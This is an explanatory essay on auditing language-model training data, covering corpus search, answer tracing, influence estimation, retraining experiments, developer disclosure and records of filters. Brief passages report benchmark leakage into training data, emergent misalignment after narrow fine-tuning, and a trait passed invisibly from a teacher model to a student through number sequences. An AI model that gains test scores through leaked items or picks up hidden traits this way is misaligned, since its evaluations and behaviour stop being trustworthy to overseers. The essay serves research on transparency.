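Anyone who has the corpus can search it for a phrase. Infini-gram, a search engine for corpora, makes this fast by sorting every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and last. Each step of the search halves the remaining range, so searching a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

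Building and storing the index takes most of the resources. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes software that builds a compressed index 18 times as fast as the best earlier software of its kind, with less than a third of the memory. It can also search the index on disk, so the computer doesn't need enough memory to hold the whole corpus.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used infini-gram to check whether OLMo models could have memorised two old tests of reasoning about sentences. It searched the OLMo 2 corpus for 13-word sequences from each test item. For one test, the corpus contained many of the source texts the items were written from, but rarely the items themselves. A reader could not have learned from benchmark scores alone whether the corpus contained the items or only their sources.

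Searching only part of a corpus gives much weaker evidence. Su and colleagues scanned 55 billion tokens of FineWeb for 13-word sequences from their test items and found few matches, mostly from source pages such as WikiHow. That sample is less than 1% of FineWeb, and a random sample of its size would usually miss a passage that occurs once. They acknowledge that their scan cannot rule out overlap, especially in other models' corpora.

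Counts can also measure a filter's effect, if the text from before filtering is available. Suppose a phrase occurs 8,000 times in the crawl and 400 times in the finished corpus, so 5% of its occurrences survived. If 30% of all text survived, the phrase's share of the corpus is a sixth of what it was in the crawl. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4's word list this way because they had a version of the corpus made without it. From the finished corpus alone, they could have counted only what remained after filtering.

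Exact search also misses paraphrases, and some effects of training text may not be visible in its wording. In a 2025 study published on Anthropic's blog, researchers trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. Searching those sequences for owls would have found nothing. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same base model, so it matters mainly for corpora that contain text from a closely related model.

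### Tracing an answer to matching passages

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, reverse the search, starting from something a model wrote. Their tool compares an answer by an OLMo model with all of that model's training data, which for the largest version is 3.2 billion documents and includes the text used in post-training. It works in several steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
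2. Multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. For every 100 tokens of the answer, the tool keeps five.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each remaining stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the question and answer together.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found pages containing the same words. A user can open such a page and often follow it to the original website to judge the source's reliability. In another example, a step in the model's solution to a competition problem appeared verbatim in its post-training data, which helps explain how a model can produce a correct calculation.

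The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. It runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of fast disks. This costs little compared with training a model, but more than most people who might want to check one can afford. Users don't need their own copy, since the Allen Institute for AI runs the tool on its website.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as proof that the passage caused the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. The model might have written the same words after learning the fact from other pages. If an answer leaves out a point of view because filters removed the pages that expressed it, the tool cannot retrieve those pages and will show only ones that agree with what the model wrote.

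### Estimating the influence of a document

To find out what a document contributed, one would ideally train the model again without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let L(q) be the model's loss on some text q, for example an answer of interest. If the corpus has n equally weighted documents and someone removes document z, then approximately

change in L(q) = (1/n) g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

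Here g(q) and g(z) are the gradients of the loss on the two texts, which measure how that loss responds to a small change in each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradients change as the parameters change. A positive result means the model would assign q a lower probability if it had not been trained on z.

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. Researchers have to approximate it or avoid it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the exact calculation intractable at the scale of its model. It instead retrieves training text with a similar meaning to the output, which does not measure whether that text caused the output.

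*Small edits, large models* (2026) describes two other methods. TrackStar ranks documents by how closely their gradients align with the gradient of a query. MAGIC fine-tunes a model on the documents, then works backwards through every training step to estimate how the result would have differed without each document. MAGIC estimates a document's effect more directly, but the score depends on the order in which the model read the documents, so estimates from a single run can be noisy. The TrackStar analysis covered 72 documents, while a pretraining corpus has billions.

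Even the approximations that run at scale are unreliable at finding the relevant text. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence methods rank training text with a certain property above the rest. The methods' best results ranged from 86% for sentences like "there were many guests" to 30% for the grammar of words like "herself". BM25, an old search formula that scores documents by shared words, with more weight on rare ones, found the "herself" examples perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in earlier research, where BM25 beat gradient methods on some benchmarks and lost on others.

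These methods also work better for studying single documents than for studying filters. A filter removes millions of pages, each of which may have had a negligible influence, and the errors accumulate when millions of small estimates are added together. In principle the formula can estimate the effect of putting a removed page back, but only if somebody has kept the page.

### Retraining with one choice changed

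Of these tools, only retraining directly measures the effect of a choice. *Rewriting History* (2025) proposes a way to retrain without starting over. A developer who has saved checkpoints of the model and the order of its training data can return to a checkpoint, change the text that came next and train forward again. Repeating the same stretch of training with the original text reproduces the original model, so the two results differ only because of the change.

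Restarting training from a saved checkpoint with different data tests a change to only part of the training. If a developer filtered the whole corpus, replaying the last tenth of training with unfiltered text shows what that tenth would do to a model already trained on filtered text. Filtering from the start could have a larger or smaller effect. To run this test, outsiders need the checkpoints, the data in its original order and the exact training settings, which few developers release.

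Outsiders usually can't test a developer's choice of training data at full scale because it takes too much computation. The two models with the inserted correlations each had fewer than a billion parameters, and the untreated one trained on 7.35 billion tokens using a single machine with eight graphics processors. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so one pass over the OLMo 2 corpus with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 20,000 times as much as that untreated run. A fair test needs at least two such passes. Outsiders can therefore test a choice on small models, without being sure that the result carries over to larger ones, or trust the developer's own comparison.

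### What outsiders can infer about a closed model

Researchers who can't see the corpus have to infer its contents from the model's output. Memorised text is the best evidence. Suppose a model that had not trained on a passage would complete it correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a model that had would do so once in ten. If both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, a correct completion raises the probability that the model trained on the passage to 99%. A failure lowers it only to 47%, because models don't memorise most of their training text. Such tests can therefore show that a text was in the corpus, as with the state-coordinated phrases that Waight and colleagues tested, but they can hardly ever show that a filter removed it.

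If a model can state details of a hidden test, the test may have been in its training data, and the evidence is stronger when the details are hard to guess. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, gave the pitch ranges of all four voices. The instructions never mentioned these ranges, but a hidden test checked for exactly those values. The paper takes this as a sign that the test had leaked into the training data. Music textbooks also give standard ranges for the four voices, though, so the match would be more convincing if the numbers were arbitrary.

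Differences between a model's answers in two languages are even weaker evidence, because post-training or the connotations of a translated question can also cause them. Waight and colleagues could argue that state media was the most likely cause only because they also ran a training experiment and searched open corpora.

Some researchers study a closed corpus through an open one that probably resembles it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for text that might explain why models trained on a narrow set of bad examples start to behave badly in general. The models' corpora were not public, so the study searched an open corpus from the makers of Olmo. This method can identify the kind of content that may matter, since the open and closed corpora both consist mainly of web pages. However, it cannot establish that the models were trained on the documents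 it found, and it is least useful for studying choices that differ between developers. The study did not have the budget to test the documents by adding them to the training data or removing them.

Outsiders could also ask the model about its training data. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned facts into models, told them that they had recently received new information, true or false, and asked what it was. The models struggled to answer in one attempt but often identified the fact after a second model questioned them over four turns. This may be partly because the training documents happened to describe the facts as surprising. Questioning is even less useful for detecting filtering, because a model can't report the contents of pages that were removed before training.

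If the weights are public, researchers can compare a model's token probabilities before and after a stage of training. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this to discover what fine-tuning taught a model. When the fine-tuning data also included ordinary pretraining text, tokens related to the facts it had been taught stood out less. A choice about pretraining data would probably be even harder to detect this way, because its effects are spread across the whole corpus and there is no earlier version of the model to compare against.

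### What developers disclose

The remaining source is what developers write about their own data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 pretraining requirements from the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on what they disclose. All 41 have public weights, and for 14 of them the developers also released training code and data or enough information to reproduce them. The table lists some of the requirements and how many releases met each.

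| Requirement | Weights only (27) | Code and data as well (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of data processing | 14 | 14 |
| Methods of data processing | 10 | 14 |
| Techniques of data processing | 6 | 14 |
| Shares of different languages | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of different subject areas | 0 | 3 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | 0 |

Releases with only their weights public met 5.2 requirements on average, while the others met 16.1. Much of that gap comes from how the groups are defined. The zeros also need careful reading, because a developer that measured overlap with only some of the tests it used would fail the last requirement. Where the data is public, an outsider can count the languages even if the developer never did.

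Newer releases often disclose less than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave the share of each, but its later reports contain no equivalent list. Total scores can hide such changes. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained credit for three requirements and lost it for three others. When a release loses credit for a requirement, a reader of the newer report can no longer tell whether the old description still applies. Islam and Zaman point out that the loss doesn't prove that the developer changed its practice or withdrew a document.

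Two laws now require some disclosure, and Will Orr reviews their early results in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired them and cleaned or filtered them, and whether they contain copyrighted or private material. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training data.

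Orr calls early compliance broad and vague. His example is OpenAI's statement under the Californian law. It lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from other companies, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. He adds that the Transparency Index of December 2025 still ranked the composition of training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

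No one could work out a selection weight from a developer's statement that it is "filtering for quality." That phrase could truthfully describe a filter that keeps the same share of two groups' pages, or one that keeps three times as large a share of one group's pages as of the other's.

Orr argues that more detail about a dataset's contents would not be enough either. A list of contents doesn't explain why developers included each item, and people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Developers improvise and revise as they build datasets, then describe the process as a tidy sequence, as if no other choices were possible. He also points to choices made before a dataset exists. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they fetch first.

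A summary of a dataset's contents can't replace an account of how it was made, but access to the contents has revealed a good deal. Dodge and colleagues found the uneven effects of C4's word list by examining text, and knowing why the developers chose the list would not have revealed them. Stated reasons are also hard to verify, since a developer can come up with a respectable one afterwards. They are most useful alongside the measurements the developer relied on.

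### The developers' case for secrecy

xAI has made the legal argument against disclosure in court. It challenged the Californian law on the grounds that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments to the US constitution. According to Orr, a federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

The claim about trade secrets has some merit. In the DCLM and Nemotron-CC experiments, better filtering raised the scores of otherwise identical models by many points, so a good recipe is worth money, and a competitor could copy it cheaply. Developers therefore have a reason to keep exact mixture weights or a trained classifier secret. They have less reason to withhold the share of pages that a filter removed from each language or dialect, which would help a competitor very little.

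Orr writes that copyright litigation has also given developers an incentive to keep their datasets opaque. This is an understandable business reason for secrecy but a weak public justification, because copyright holders need to know what the datasets contain to find out whether they have a claim.

Privacy is a better argument, at least against publishing a whole corpus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can make personal details, copyrighted text and abuse in the training data easier to find. Publishing detailed filter rules would also help spammers and propagandists write pages that pass the filters. But developers could give outsiders some access without publishing everything. They could run a tracing service like OLMoTrace on their own corpus, with personal details hidden, since the method works for any model whose operator has the training data. They could also let an independent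 auditor search the corpus and publish only totals. Islam and Zaman mention Data Portraits, a 2023 project that lets people check whether a text is in a corpus.

### What a useful record of a filter would contain

A record of a filter should let an outsider estimate whose text the filter removed and how often it was wrong. The record would start with the rule or classifier, its threshold and its place in the pipeline. For a classifier, it would also identify the examples of good and bad text, or the instructions given to whoever graded them, because those define what the filter treats as quality.

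It would then give the number of documents and tokens before and after the step, broken down by language, source and subject, and by dialect or region where the developer can estimate them. Those estimates need error rates, because the dialect model in the C4 audits was often wrong. Removal rates alone are ambiguous, as the earlier example of a word list and two equally harmful groups showed. The developer would therefore also have people read a random sample of the removed pages from each group. In that example, the record would contain these figures.

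| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages removed | 5.9% | 23% |
| Acceptable pages among those removed | 32% | 83% |
| Acceptable pages removed, as a share of all pages | 1.9% | 19% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, and it shows that the filter wrongly removed ten times as large a share of group B's text. Checking a random sample of 400 removed pages per group would be enough to estimate the second row to within about five percentage points. The people checking would disagree on some pages, and the record should report how often they did. A sample of the pages that passed would show how much harmful text the filter missed.

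The record should also include the alternatives the developer tried and their results. FineWeb-Edu's minimum grade of 3 looks like a technical setting until readers can compare its results with those for a minimum of 2. They can then see what the developer gave up for better science scores by choosing the stricter minimum, and object to that choice. Penedo and colleagues already publish much of this for FineWeb, including rules they tested and dropped.

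Each new release needs an updated record. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state which descriptions of pretraining still apply, which have changed and where to find the evidence. A link to the old record is enough if the filter is the same. The record should also list the tests that the developer checked for overlap with the training data, and the limits of those checks.

Most of this takes little effort if the developer plans for it, but it may be impossible to reconstruct later because the removed pages are often gone. A developer could keep a random sample of one in every 10,000 documents that enter the pipeline and note which step, if any, removed each one. For a pool the size of Olmo 3's, the sample would be about 25 million documents, which would fit on a single hard disk. An auditor could then use it to investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the developer built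 the corpus.
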